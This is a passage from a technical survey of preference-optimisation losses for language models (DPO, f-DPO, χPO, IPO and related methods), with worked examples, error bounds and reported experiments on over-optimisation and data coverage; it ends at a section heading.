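The zero in the chi-squared row is exact. For this divergence the candidate solution is t = 1 + (r − r̄)/β, where r̄ is the average reward under the reference model, here 0.7. This gives −0.4 for A, but a probability cannot be negative, so A gets zero and the other two share all the probability.

For B and C, the reward minus β f′(t) is 0.9. For A it is 0 − 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, so the equality behind the loss fails. B's reward exceeds A's by 1, so annotators prefer B 73% of the time. But the chi-squared formula, applied to the optimal probabilities, gives a reward difference of 0.5 × [0.2 − (−1)] = 0.6, which corresponds to preferring B 65% of the time. Training on the annotators' choices would push the model away from the optimum the loss was supposed to find.

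No correction to the formula can recover A's reward from the optimal model, because that model is the same whether the reward is 0.4, 0 or −10.

The problem does not arise with a large β. All the probabilities are positive once β exceeds the gap between the average reward and the lowest one, which is 0.7 in this example. But developers do not know the true rewards in advance, and they commonly use values of β such as 0.1 or 0.01.

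Huang and colleagues solve the problem by adding the KL divergence to the chi-squared divergence. This gives the link function t + log t, where t is the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. The logarithm tends to −∞ at zero, so every response keeps some probability, as the derivation of the loss requires. Their method, χPO (chi-squared preference optimisation), uses the f-DPO loss with this link function and clips the difference inside σ to within twice the maximum reward in either direction. They include the chi-squared term because it tracks how unreliable a reward estimate from limited data becomes as the policy moves away from the reference model.

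In theory, the weight of the KL term hardly matters, since Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantees for the link t + γ log t for any γ in (0, 1]. At γ = 0.1, the optimum in the three-response example is about (0.0003, 0.371, 0.629), almost the same as for chi-squared alone. A's reward can now be recovered from its probability, though that probability is very small.

### What the link function does during training

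Each training step changes log probabilities. Raising the log probability of a response by a small amount changes its implicit reward by β t f″(t) times that amount. For DPO this factor is always β, while for other divergences it depends on how far the response has already moved:

| t f″(t) | t = 0.1 | t = 1 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forward KL | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
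| Chi-squared plus KL | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |

In the earlier example, where annotators prefer one response three times out of four, DPO at β = 0.1 requires the preferred response's density ratio to be 59,049 times the rejected one's. With chi-squared plus KL, if the rejected response stays at a ratio of 1, the preferred one needs to rise only to 9.7. Other solutions are also possible. For example, the preferred response can stay at 1 while the rejected one falls to about 1/22,000.

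With forward KL, the model can fit this pair only if the rejected response loses more than nine tenths of its probability. If the rejected response stays at a ratio of 1, the difference inside σ stays below 0.1 and the implied preference below 53%, however probable the preferred response becomes.

### Accuracy, diversity and calibration

Wang and colleagues mainly hoped that other divergences would keep answers varied, since models trained with a KL penalty tend to repeat similar ones. Their 2023 experiments used models that are small by current standards. They tested KL, forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and the α-divergences, a family that runs from KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1. They did not test chi-squared, which their condition excludes.

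The main comparison used Pythia 2.8B, trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, with 25 responses sampled for each test prompt. Entropy measures how spread out the model's predictions are, and distinct-2 is the number of different adjacent word pairs in the output divided by the total number of such pairs.

| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
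| KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Accuracy appears to be the share of held-out comparisons that the implicit reward ranks as the annotators did. Forward KL gave the most varied output but ranked pairs little better than chance. All six accuracies are whole multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test on 256 pairs and a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The difference between KL and Jensen-Shannon would then be a single pair, but the 13-point gap between KL and forward KL is much too large to be noise.

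GPT-4 compared the models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and ranked the Jensen-Shannon model first, followed by the KL, α-divergence and forward KL models. The order is uncertain because there were so few questions, but it fits the later finding that a DPO model's accuracy on preference pairs is a poor predictor of the quality of its answers.

A separate test on film reviews compared f-DPO with PPO, using GPT-2-large as the model and a sentiment classifier as the reward. At a given divergence from the reference model, f-DPO reached a higher reward than PPO. PPO became unstable when its reward included a forward KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty, because these penalties vary over a much wider range than the reverse KL penalty. Moving the penalty into a separate loss term helped.

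The last experiment measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its chance of being right. This error grew as training went on, and a larger β slowed the growth. Wang and colleagues also prove that the error can increase by at most 2√(2K) when the KL divergence between two models is K on each prompt. Since the error cannot exceed 1, the bound is uninformative once K passes 0.125, and preference training usually goes well beyond that.

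These experiments show that the divergence affects how varied the output is. None of them tracked answer quality over long training, so they don't establish whether the divergence affects over-optimisation.

### Methods that aim at a target distribution

f-DPO penalises the model's distance from the reference model, and each divergence leads to a different optimal model. Two other methods have similar names and use the same divergences, but they measure the model's distance from a target distribution that is fixed before the divergence is chosen.

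*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) introduced f-DPG. For preferences expressed as a reward, the target is the KL-penalised optimum p★ from the derivation of DPO. During training, the model generates responses, and each receives a pseudo-reward of −f′(p(y)/p★(y)), which is high when the response is less probable under the model than under the target. On the three-response prompt, every divergence would lead to the same answer, the KL row of the table. The divergences give different results only if the network cannot represent the target or training gets stuck before reaching it.

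Experiments with GPT-2 showed both kinds of difference. On a sentiment task, the reverse KL version scored highest on sentiment but produced the least varied text and stayed far from the target as measured by every other divergence. On tasks that required a particular word, the forward KL version did worst even when Go and colleagues measured success in forward KL, probably because its pseudo-rewards were very noisy. Forward KL also lagged when the network could represent the target exactly, so the path of training matters as well as the endpoint. Jensen-Shannon gave the best balance of preference and variety, and the methods ranked in the same order in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. These results are weak evidence about Jensen-Shannon as a penalty in f-DPO, where it changes the optimum itself.

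Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *f-PO*, also aim at a target but train on stored comparisons. Let m again be the margin inside σ in the DPO loss, and let ε be a small number that softens the annotators' labels. The loss on a pair is

(1 − ε) f(σ(m)/(1 − ε)) + ε f(σ(−m)/ε).

The density ratios enter only through m, so the link function remains a logarithm for every choice of f. What changes is how heavily the loss charges for a mismatch between the model's implied preference and the label. With f(u) = −log u and ε tending to 0, the formula reduces to the DPO loss. (Han and colleagues call this generator reverse KL, although most of the literature would call it forward KL in this position.)

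The full version of f-PO, which uses a reward score for each of many responses to a prompt, minimises the divergence from the target. The pairwise version is an approximation and, as *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) points out, does not in general have the same optimum. For example, with f(u) = u log u, ε = 0.01 and a pair on which annotators prefer one response 75% of the time, the average pairwise loss is lowest when the model implies a preference of 91%, whereas DPO's loss is lowest at 75%.

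Han and colleagues nevertheless report large gains over DPO with Pythia 2.8B. With GPT-4 as the judge, their α-divergence version beat the starting model on 84% of Reddit summaries, against 57% for DPO. EXO, an existing method that corresponds to f(u) = u log u, reached 83%, so most of the gain on this task does not require the new divergence.

For tests on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, they also replaced m with the margin of SimPO, a method that averages log probabilities over the length of a response and uses no reference model. The fair comparison for these tests is therefore with SimPO. After a search over α, f-PO beat SimPO by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points in four settings on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate. These gains are comparable to the benchmark's sampling error.

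## Data coverage and the argument for the chi-squared divergence

Huang and colleagues argue that over-optimisation in offline training comes partly from the loss. If it came only from a lack of data, changing the loss would not help. They think a chi-squared penalty accounts for how little can be learned about rare responses from the comparisons, and that the KL penalty does not. They support this with a proof whose steps are short enough to check one at a time.

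### Reward error away from the data

Call any way of assigning probabilities to responses a policy, so that the reference model and the trained model are both policies. For a fixed prompt, let r be the true reward and r̂ the fitted one. Comparisons only determine differences in reward, so the natural measure of error is the error on a pair:

Δ(y, y′) = [r̂(y) − r̂(y′)] − [r(y) − r(y′)].

The training pairs are sampled from the reference model, so the argument starts by assuming that this error is small on average over such pairs. We denote the average of Δ² over these pairs by ε². Standard results on maximum likelihood imply that ε² shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, provided that the rewards are bounded and the network can represent the true rewards.

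The trained model writes different responses from the reference model, so the next step is to bound the error on those. Let y come from some policy p and y′ from the reference model q. With t = p/q, the average error is

Σ p(y) q(y′) |Δ| = Σ q(y) q(y′) · t(y) |Δ|

≤ √(Σ q(y) t(y)²) · √(Σ q(y) q(y′) Δ²) = √C(p) · ε.

The inequality holds by Cauchy-Schwarz, because the average of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares. The quantity C(p) = Σ q(y) t(y)² = Σ p(y) t(y) is the coverage coefficient of p, which is the average of the density ratio t(y) over responses drawn from p. The reference model has a coefficient of 1. A policy that always gives the same response has a coefficient of 2 if the reference model gives that response half the time, and 1,000 if the reference model gives it one time in a thousand.

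Expanding the square in the chi-squared divergence gives

½ Σ q(y) (t(y) − 1)² = ½ (C(p) − 2 + 1) = ½ (C(p) − 1),

so C(p) is 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence. A chi-squared penalty therefore lowers a policy's score by more when the reward estimates for its responses are less reliable. This is a form of pessimism, the principle of judging a policy by its estimated reward minus a charge for the uncertainty of that estimate.

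We can apply the bound to the earlier example of fluent fabrications. The reward model scored fabrications at 2 instead of −2, and they made up one in a thousand of the reference model's responses, which gives ε = 0.18.

| | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient | Average error | Bound √C · ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| KL optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.48 | 3.3 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
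| KL optimum at β = 0.2 | 4.17 | 342 | 2.33 | 3.31 |
| KL optimum at β = 0.1 | 6.86 | 991 | 3.98 | 5.63 |

Near the reference model, the bound is much larger than the actual error. Once training has concentrated the policy on the fabrications, the bound is only about 1.4 times the actual error. Cauchy-Schwarz is tight when the errors are largest where the density ratios are largest, and training on a faulty reward tends to produce this pattern. The KL divergence cannot replace C in the bound, because at β = 0.2, √KL · ε is 0.37, while the actual error is 2.33.

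### A linear limit on density ratios

The KL-penalised optimum can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to exp(R/β) when rewards lie between 0 and R. With chi-squared plus KL, the penalty that Huang and colleagues use, the limit is 1 + R/β. To see why, start from the condition for the optimum,

r(y) = β (t(y) + log t(y)) + λ.

We average both sides under the reference model. The average of t is 1 and the average of log t is at most 0, so the average reward is at most β + λ. Rewards are never negative, so λ is at least −β. Hence t + log t is at most (R + β)/β. When t is above 1, log t is positive, so t ≤ 1 + R/β.

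With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11, against about 22,000 for KL. DPO could reach the same limit by raising β to 0.42, but this would also weaken its correction of errors that are clear from the data. Suppose two common responses have rewards of 0 and 1, and the better one has a density ratio of 2. Under KL at β = 0.42, the worse one keeps a ratio of 0.18. Under chi-squared plus KL at β = 0.1, its ratio falls below 0.001. The mixed penalty can therefore almost eliminate poor common responses while limiting how much more likely any rare response can become.

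### The χPO loss and its guarantee

The loss of χPO on a pair is

−log σ( clip[ β(t₊ + log t₊) − β(t₋ + log t₋) ] ),

where t₊ and t₋ are short for t(y₊) and t(y₋), and the clipping limits are −2R and 2R. True reward differences never exceed R in size, so the clipping leaves room for every correct answer. With R = 1, a pair stops influencing training once the implied preference reaches 88%.

The proof needs an explicit penalty, which this loss lacks, but a lemma supplies one. If a policy p̂ gives every response some probability and its implicit reward is defined as r̂ = β f′(t), then p̂ maximises the average of r̂ minus β times the f-divergence. This holds because r̂(y) − β f′(t(y)) is zero for every response, which satisfies the optimality condition derived earlier, and that condition is sufficient when f is convex. The model trained with χPO therefore maximises an objective with a chi-squared-plus-KL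 penalty, in which its own implicit reward replaces the true one.

The guarantee compares the trained model p̂ with any other policy π. Write T for a policy's average true reward and F for its average fitted reward. Applying the error bound to both policies gives

T(π) − T(p̂) ≤ F(π) − F(p̂) + ε√C(π) + ε√C(p̂).

By the lemma, F(π) exceeds F(p̂) by at most the difference between their penalties. The KL divergence is never negative and never more than twice the chi-squared divergence, so

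F(π) − F(p̂) ≤ (3/2) β [C(π) − 1] − ½ β [C(p̂) − 1].

The trained model's coverage coefficient is unknown and possibly huge, but it now appears twice, as ε√C(p̂) − ½βC(p̂). Whatever the value of C(p̂), this difference is at most ε²/(2β). What remains is

T(π) − T(p̂) ≤ ε√C(π) + (3/2) β C(π) + ε²/(2β).

(The published proof takes the KL divergence to be no more than the chi-squared divergence. With the factor ½ this is false: removing a response of probability 0.1 and rescaling the rest gives a KL divergence of 0.105 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.056. The correct factor of 2 only raises a constant.)

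Huang and colleagues call the middle term bias, because it comes from a penalty that also marks down good policies. The last term is the over-optimisation error, which grows as β shrinks. Take ε = 0.05 and a comparison policy with C = 4:

| β | ε√C | Bias | Over-optimisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.25 | 1.36 |

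The best choice is β = ε/√(3C), here 0.014, which brings the total to 0.27. In general, the total is then 2.7 times ε√C(π). Since ε shrinks like 1/√n, the number of comparisons needed to come within a distance s of π is proportional to C(π)/s².

### Coverage of one policy or of all

The same derivation fails for DPO because C(p̂) does not drop out. With a KL penalty, the remaining terms are ε√C(p̂) − β KL(p̂), and this difference has no fixed upper bound because the coverage coefficient can be very large while the KL divergence is modest. The bound for DPO therefore depends on how well the data cover the policy that training produces. A guarantee made before training must assume that the data cover every policy the network could represent. This condition, called all-policy coverage, cannot realistically be met for language models, because some text is always extremely rare under the reference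 model.

χPO needs only single-policy coverage. For each policy π separately, the trained model does nearly as well as π if the data cover π. As the reference model has a coefficient of 1, the trained model also cannot end up much worse than where it started, given enough comparisons and a suitable β. The guarantee gives little help in matching a policy whose responses the reference model hardly ever writes, however good they are.

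A missing guarantee does not prove that DPO fails. Huang and colleagues therefore construct a case in which it does.

### A prompt with four responses

The prompt has four possible responses. The baseline has a true reward of 0.5, the good response has 1, and the bad response and the filler have 0. With n comparisons, the reference model assigns probability ½ to the baseline, 1/(2n) to each of the good and bad responses, and the rest to the filler. The reward model can be only one of two functions, the true reward function or one that swaps the rewards of the good and bad responses.

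For n = 10, the ten comparisons contain 20 responses, and with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or 12%, none of them is the good or the bad one. Both candidates then fit the data equally well. Suppose that the fit picks the wrong one. At β = 0.1, the result is:

| | Baseline | Good | Bad | Filler | Average fitted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
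| Fitted reward | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | | |
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.400 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| DPO | 0.063 | below 0.001 | 0.937 | below 0.001 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| χPO | 0.723 | 0.002 | 0.259 | 0.016 | 0.62 | 0.36 |

For DPO, each reference probability is multiplied by exp(10 × fitted reward). The baseline gets a weight of 0.5 × 148 = 74 and the bad response gets 0.05 × 22,026 = 1,101, which outweighs everything else. For χPO, the optimum has λ = 0.318 and density ratios of 1.447 for the baseline, 5.173 for the bad response and 0.040 for each of the other two. The bad response rises to only about five times its reference probability, so the model mostly gives the baseline, which is the only response with both a decent score and good data coverage.

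A single value of β is not a fair test, because the same β makes for a stronger penalty under χPO. Repeating the calculation for other values gives:

| β | Bad response, DPO | True reward, DPO | Bad response, χPO | True reward, χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.33 | 7% | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 0.33 | 9% | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 53% | 0.22 | 15% | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 94% | 0.03 | 26% | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 45% | 0.28 |
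| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 97% | 0.02 |

With β tuned for each method, DPO reaches 0.34 and χPO reaches 0.37, a much smaller gap than at β = 0.1. χPO works over a wider range of β, but it also collapses when β is small enough. The theory predicts this because its over-optimisation term grows as 1/β.

More data widen the relative gap between DPO and χPO. At n = 10,000, again with the wrong fit and the best β for each, DPO falls about 0.01 below the baseline's reward of 0.5 and χPO about 0.0003 below it. DPO still converges here, with β close to 1/log n. To rule out every β, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, on which one response has probability ½ and is better than the rest by only log 2/(2 log n) (0.038 at n = 10,000). DPO gives this response at most two thirds of the probability if β is at least 1/(2 log n), and fails on the first prompt if β is smaller. Its total shortfall on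 the two prompts therefore shrinks no faster than 1/log n, while the bound for χPO shrinks as 1/√n. DPO with an added fine-tuning term fails on the same two prompts.

The example also shows that pessimism sacrifices reward when the fit is right to limit the loss when it is wrong. Had the fit picked the correct reward function, DPO would have earned 0.97 at β = 0.1 and χPO only 0.62. If the fit is equally likely to pick either candidate, DPO earns 0.50 on average and χPO 0.49. The case for χPO here therefore rests on avoiding the worst outcome, which is what the guarantee addresses. In practice the odds are probably less favourable to DPO. When Gao and colleagues optimised against learned rewards, the true reward fell on average over many prompts, so high scores far from the data were wrong more than half the time.

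### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The proof assumes realisability, meaning that the network can represent the exact optimum of the penalised objective for the true reward. Equivalently, some setting of the weights has implicit rewards equal to the true ones, up to a constant for each prompt. If no setting does, ε eventually stops shrinking as comparisons are added, and neither penalty can remove the remaining error.

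The full theorem has the same three terms as above, but replaces ε, up to constants, with V e²ᴿ √(log(|Π|/δ)/n). Here |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and V is the largest difference in implicit reward between two responses. For R = 1, V = 2, a comparison policy with C = 2, only two candidate policies and δ = 5%, the bound falls below 1, the entire range of rewards, only after about 7.5 million comparisons. This calculation uses the theorem's explicit constants and the best β. A real network can represent far more than two policies. Counting each setting of a billion 16-bit weights as a policy makes log |Π| about 11 billion. Networks generalise much better than such counts suggest, which the theorem does not explain. It is therefore better evidence about how the error scales with coverage than about how many comparisons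 a developer needs.

The factor e²ᴿ comes from the Bradley-Terry model, and Huang and colleagues point out that earlier analyses have it too. The model's logistic function flattens out for large differences in reward. A response whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 6 wins 99.8%, so telling the two differences apart takes many comparisons. Raising R from 1 to 3 multiplies the number of comparisons the bound requires by e⁸, or about 3,000, before counting any growth in V.

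**Bounded implicit rewards.** V limits how much the implicit reward β(t + log t) can differ between any two responses, for every policy the network can represent. The optimal policy satisfies this limit with V = 2R, so in principle one could discard all policies that don't, but in practice this would require checking every pair of responses under every setting of the weights. Clipping inside the loss removes V from the error bound for pairs from the reference model, but the bound for the trained model's own responses still depends on V.

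Huang and colleagues avoid V with another algorithm, χ²-RLHF, which trains a separate reward model with scores between 0 and R. It needs no KL term because it doesn't infer rewards from a policy's probabilities. It penalises each response by β t/(1 + ηt) instead of βt, where η is a small constant. Since t/(1 + ηt) can't exceed 1/η, a few responses with enormous density ratios cannot dominate the estimate of the penalty. The algorithm adds a training stage, and an error term because that stage uses a finite number of prompts. Prompts need no human labels, so developers can make this term small at little expense by using more of them.

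The density ratio in the theory is for the whole response, so it is a product over tokens. If each of 200 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the ratio is about 17,000. A policy whose typical responses have such ratios has a coverage coefficient of about that size, and matching that policy would take about 17,000 times as many comparisons as matching the reference model. A limit of 11 on the density ratio allows the tokens of a 200-token answer to become only 1.2% more likely on average, compared with 5.1% for DPO's limit of 22,000. A guarantee that depends only on the coverage of a single policy can therefore still be weak for long answers, because even modest changes per token produce policies with poor coverage.

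Large ratios also made training unstable. In most of the runs behind their reported win rates, Huang and colleagues replaced t in the link function with its fourth root and limited the exponent for numerical stability. They state, without writing out the proof, that this milder penalty also has a single-policy guarantee, with a slower rate. However, it limits density ratios much more loosely. By the argument used earlier, the fourth root of t is at most 1 + R/β, so at R = 1 and β = 0.1 the limit on t rises from 11 to 14,641, not far below the limit for DPO. At β = 0.05 it is about 194,000, against 485 million for DPO.

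The best β depends on the unknown coverage coefficient C(π) of the best policy to compare against. Setting β proportional to ε alone avoids the need to know this coefficient, but the guarantee then worsens in proportion to C(π) instead of its square root. For a policy with a coefficient of 100, that is ten times worse. Huang and colleagues prove that a single β can achieve the better rate against all policies at once, but they say it is unclear how to find it from data.

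**Preferences without a reward.** The argument for the chi-squared divergence assumes that a reward underlies the comparisons. Real preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The usual goal is then a minimax winner, the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of such a winner is not enough to find one. In their construction, responses a, b and c all tie with each other, and the reference model never writes a fourth response, d. In one version, a ties with d and b always loses to d. In the other, a and b swap roles. Because d never appears in the data, the two versions look the same, and any method falls short by a fixed amount in at least one of them, no matter how many comparisons it has.

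This cannot happen with a true reward, because the value of a does not depend on how it performs against d. For general preferences, Huang and colleagues propose an iterative version of χPO. Its guarantee requires that, for every policy, the data cover some opponent that does nearly as well against that policy as the best opponent would.

### Pessimism with a KL penalty

The chi-squared divergence is one way to penalise uncertainty, but the penalty can also be applied directly to the reward. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies this second approach. In a contextual bandit, a learner sees a context, takes one action and receives a reward, much as a language model sees a prompt and gives one response. The main analysis uses noisy numerical rewards, and the paper extends it to comparisons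 under the Bradley-Terry model.

For the KL penalty, their algorithm fits a reward function by least squares and subtracts an uncertainty term from each response's score. This term is large for responses on which two reward functions that agree on the data can still disagree. If each response has a separate reward, the term is proportional to 1/√q(y). The algorithm then outputs the usual KL-penalised optimum for the reduced scores.

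On the four-response prompt, subtracting a made-up uncertainty penalty of 0.2/√q(y) reduces the fitted reward of the baseline response from 0.5 to 0.22 and that of the bad response from 1 to 0.11. The KL optimum at β = 0.1 then produces the baseline response 96% of the time and has a true reward of 0.48, which is more than χPO achieves at any β. Halving the uncertainty penalty lowers the true reward to 0.29. So a KL penalty can be safe on this prompt if something else accounts for the uncertainty.

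Zhao and colleagues prove that this algorithm comes within s of the best possible value with a number of samples proportional to 1/s, assuming only single-policy coverage. Earlier analyses needed either 1/s² samples or coverage of all policies. A lower bound shows that the dependence on coverage is unavoidable for the KL penalty, since in the worst case the number of samples must grow in proportion to the optimal policy's largest density ratio.

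For the chi-squared divergence, the analysis requires neither pessimism nor data coverage because the generator is strongly convex, meaning its second derivative stays above some positive number. That derivative is always 1 for chi-squared, but for KL it is 1/t, which approaches zero as the density ratio t grows. In simulations with 2 and 100 possible actions, the shortfall fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples. Under KL, the shortfall was larger when the data covered the optimal policy poorly, while under chi-squared, coverage made almost no difference once there were enough samples.

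These results look stronger than those for χPO, but they use a different measure of success. Zhao and colleagues consider a policy good if it nearly maximises the reward minus the penalty, at a fixed β. Huang and colleagues judge a policy by its true reward alone. A strong chi-squared penalty keeps the optimum close to the reference model, where the reward estimates are accurate, so that optimum is easy to find even if its true reward is low.

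The number of samples depends on coverage again when the guarantee for the penalised objective is converted into one for the true reward. Under the chi-squared penalty, coming within s of the penalised optimum takes about 1/(βs) samples, ignoring logarithms and the complexity of the reward functions. The learned policy's true reward can then fall short of that of a comparison policy π by up to s + βχ²(π), where χ²(π) is the chi-squared divergence of π. Setting β = s/χ²(π) keeps the second term at s, and the number of samples becomes about χ²(π)/s². Since the coverage coefficient is 1 plus twice the divergence, this is essentially the rate that Huang and colleagues obtained for χPO, so the two theories agree when both are stated in terms of true reward.

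*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains the 1/s rate for forward KL, again with a pessimistic algorithm. Forward KL on its own still allows a rare response with a high enough score to receive almost all of the probability, so a fast rate for a penalised objective is not evidence that the penalty itself prevents over-optimisation.

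Pessimism in the reward is hard to apply to language models mainly because the uncertainty penalty is hard to compute. The simple formula 1/√q(y) treats every response as unrelated to every other, which would make the penalty enormous for long texts. A realistic penalty has to reflect what the network learns about one response from similar ones, and for neural networks only heuristic estimates of this exist. The chi-squared penalty's main practical advantage over a more precise uncertainty penalty is that it needs only the two probabilities DPO already computes for each response.

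## Whether the loss enforces the divergence it was derived from

The derivation of DPO-style losses assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that the data show how often each response beats the other. Preference datasets often contain only one label per pair, so the preferred response has an observed win rate of 100% even if the two were almost equally good. On such data, β can fail to keep the trained model close to the reference model.

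### When one response always wins

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a pair in which one response always wins. If g is the difference between the two log density ratios, log t(y₊) − log t(y₋), then the DPO loss on the pair is −log σ(βg). This loss keeps falling as g grows and never reaches a minimum. As g goes to infinity, the probability of the losing response goes to zero.

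At a win rate of 75%, the odds of winning are 3 to 1 and the loss is lowest when the gap g equals log 3/β, so β sets the size of the gap. At a win rate of 100%, the log-odds are infinite, so the loss keeps falling as g grows, and a larger β doesn't limit the gap.

The true preference need not be this one-sided. If annotators favour one response 80% of the time, a single label still gives an observed win rate of 0% or 100%, and even three labels all agree 52% of the time.

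To test the argument, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a model with three possible responses and one parameter for each. In the data, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. At every β they tried, DPO converged to always giving A. They expect the reverse case to be more common in real data, in which a response appears once, loses, and DPO pushes its probability to zero.

They also argue that RLHF with a separate reward model is less exposed, because developers regularise the reward model and its scores stay finite. This advantage comes more from the regularisation than from the second stage. If reward model training stops at a difference of 3 between two responses, the KL-penalised optimum has a gap of 3/β, the same as DPO stopped at an implicit reward difference of 3.

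### The IPO loss

Under the Bradley-Terry model, differences in reward are log odds of winning, which have no upper limit. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO instead defines a response's reward as its probability of beating a random response from the source of the training data. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so the KL penalty always has a finite reward to balance.

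The loss follows from counting each comparison in both orders, with a label of 1 for the winner against the loser and 0 for the loser against the winner. The average squared error is

½[(g − 1/β)² + g²] = (g − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²).

The last term is constant, so IPO minimises (g − 1/(2β))². Once the gap g exceeds 1/(2β), widening it further raises the loss, so training reduces it towards that value.

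Published versions of the loss differ in scale. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes it as (βg − ½)², where g is the gap. The earlier comparison of DPO, IPO and SLiC uses (m − 1)², which has a target twice as large, so β = 0.1 there corresponds to β = 0.05 here.

For the dataset of three comparisons and a reference model that gives each response a third of the probability, the exact solutions are:

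| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, any β | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO, β = 10 | 0.344 | 0.333 | 0.322 |
| IPO, β = 1 | 0.448 | 0.321 | 0.230 |
| IPO, β = 0.1 | 0.964 | 0.034 | 0.001 |

Under IPO, β again determines how far the model moves, which fits the lower KL divergences that IPO reached in the summarisation experiments.

### What IPO gives up

IPO loses information about how strong a preference is. If a pair has many labels and the preferred response wins a share w of them, the IPO loss on that pair is lowest at a gap of g = (2w − 1)/(2β). Win rates of 99% and 99.99% give gaps of 0.49/β and 0.50/β, whereas DPO's gaps are 4.6/β and 9.2/β. With one label per pair, IPO's target gap is the same whether the preference is narrow or overwhelming.

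The reward also depends on which responses the dataset compares, so a mediocre response scores well if it is mostly compared with bad ones. A Bradley-Terry reward, where that model holds, is the same whichever response it is compared with.

A finite target can still be loose. At β = 0.01 the target gap is 50, so the preferred response's density ratio should be about 5 × 10²¹ times the rejected one's.

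IPO's target also constrains only the responses in the comparisons. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that infinitely many models can then minimise the loss, so IPO leaves the probability of unseen responses as unconstrained as DPO does.

One example comparing DPO with IPO is less convincing. With four responses and β = 0.1, DPO chose a response that beats one rival 99% of the time but loses to each of the others 75% of the time, while IPO chose the response that beats every rival 75% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, the exact minima of the two losses cannot explain this difference, because a Bradley-Terry fit then ranks responses by total wins, which also puts IPO's choice first. The result probably reflects how the pairs were sampled or how far training had progressed.

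### Minima that ignore the reference model

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, extend the argument about unlimited gaps to every valid f-DPO loss. For a pair with a single label, the loss applies σ to the difference β f′(t₊) − β f′(t₋). If the preferred response keeps any fixed positive probability while the rejected response's probability goes to zero, then f′(t₋) tends to −∞ for the losses that Wang and colleagues allow. The difference therefore grows without limit, and the loss tends to zero, the lowest value it can approach. This holds for every reference model and every β > 0. Switching to another divergence that Wang and colleagues allow cannot remove the problem.

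These minima come from the condition at zero that Pipano and colleagues showed makes the derivation valid. The plain chi-squared link falls only to −1 at zero, so reducing the rejected response's probability to zero adds only β to the argument of σ. This finite limit also means that the loss does not generally recover the penalised optimum.

Pipano and colleagues also prove that the loss is the same whether the penalty covers all responses or only the compared ones. This is because the derivation moves a little probability between the two responses of a pair, which changes both versions of the penalty by the same amount. The two versions can still have very different optima, because penalising only the compared responses does not directly discourage the model from making other responses more likely.

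These results concern data in which the same response wins every time a given pair is compared. When preferences are uncertain and the data reflect their true frequencies, Hu and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum approaches the reference model as β grows. They also ran an experiment with labels drawn from known preferences among three responses and a reference model of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). At β = 100, DPO, IPO and f-DPO with the Jensen-Shannon divergence all stayed near the reference model. At β = 0.00001, all three put nearly all probability on the best response. The earlier three-response experiment, in which β had no effect on DPO's solution, had only one label per pair, so whether β affects DPO depends on whether the data contain conflicting labels.

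Hu and colleagues raise another objection, which applies even when the preference probabilities are accurate. If annotators prefer one response 75% of the time, DPO at β = 1 multiplies its odds against the other response by 3. A reference model with even odds moves to 3 to 1, matching the annotators, but one that already had odds of 3 to 1 moves to 9 to 1. The loss cannot improve the first case without moving the second away from the annotators' preferences. This is a criticism of the KL-penalised objective, whose optimum multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(reward/β), and not of how well DPO enforces it. The same multiplication can fall short when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, since odds of 1 to 100 become only 3 to 100. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* makes the related point that the DPO loss can fall while the model still prefers the response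 people rejected.

### What remains under finite training

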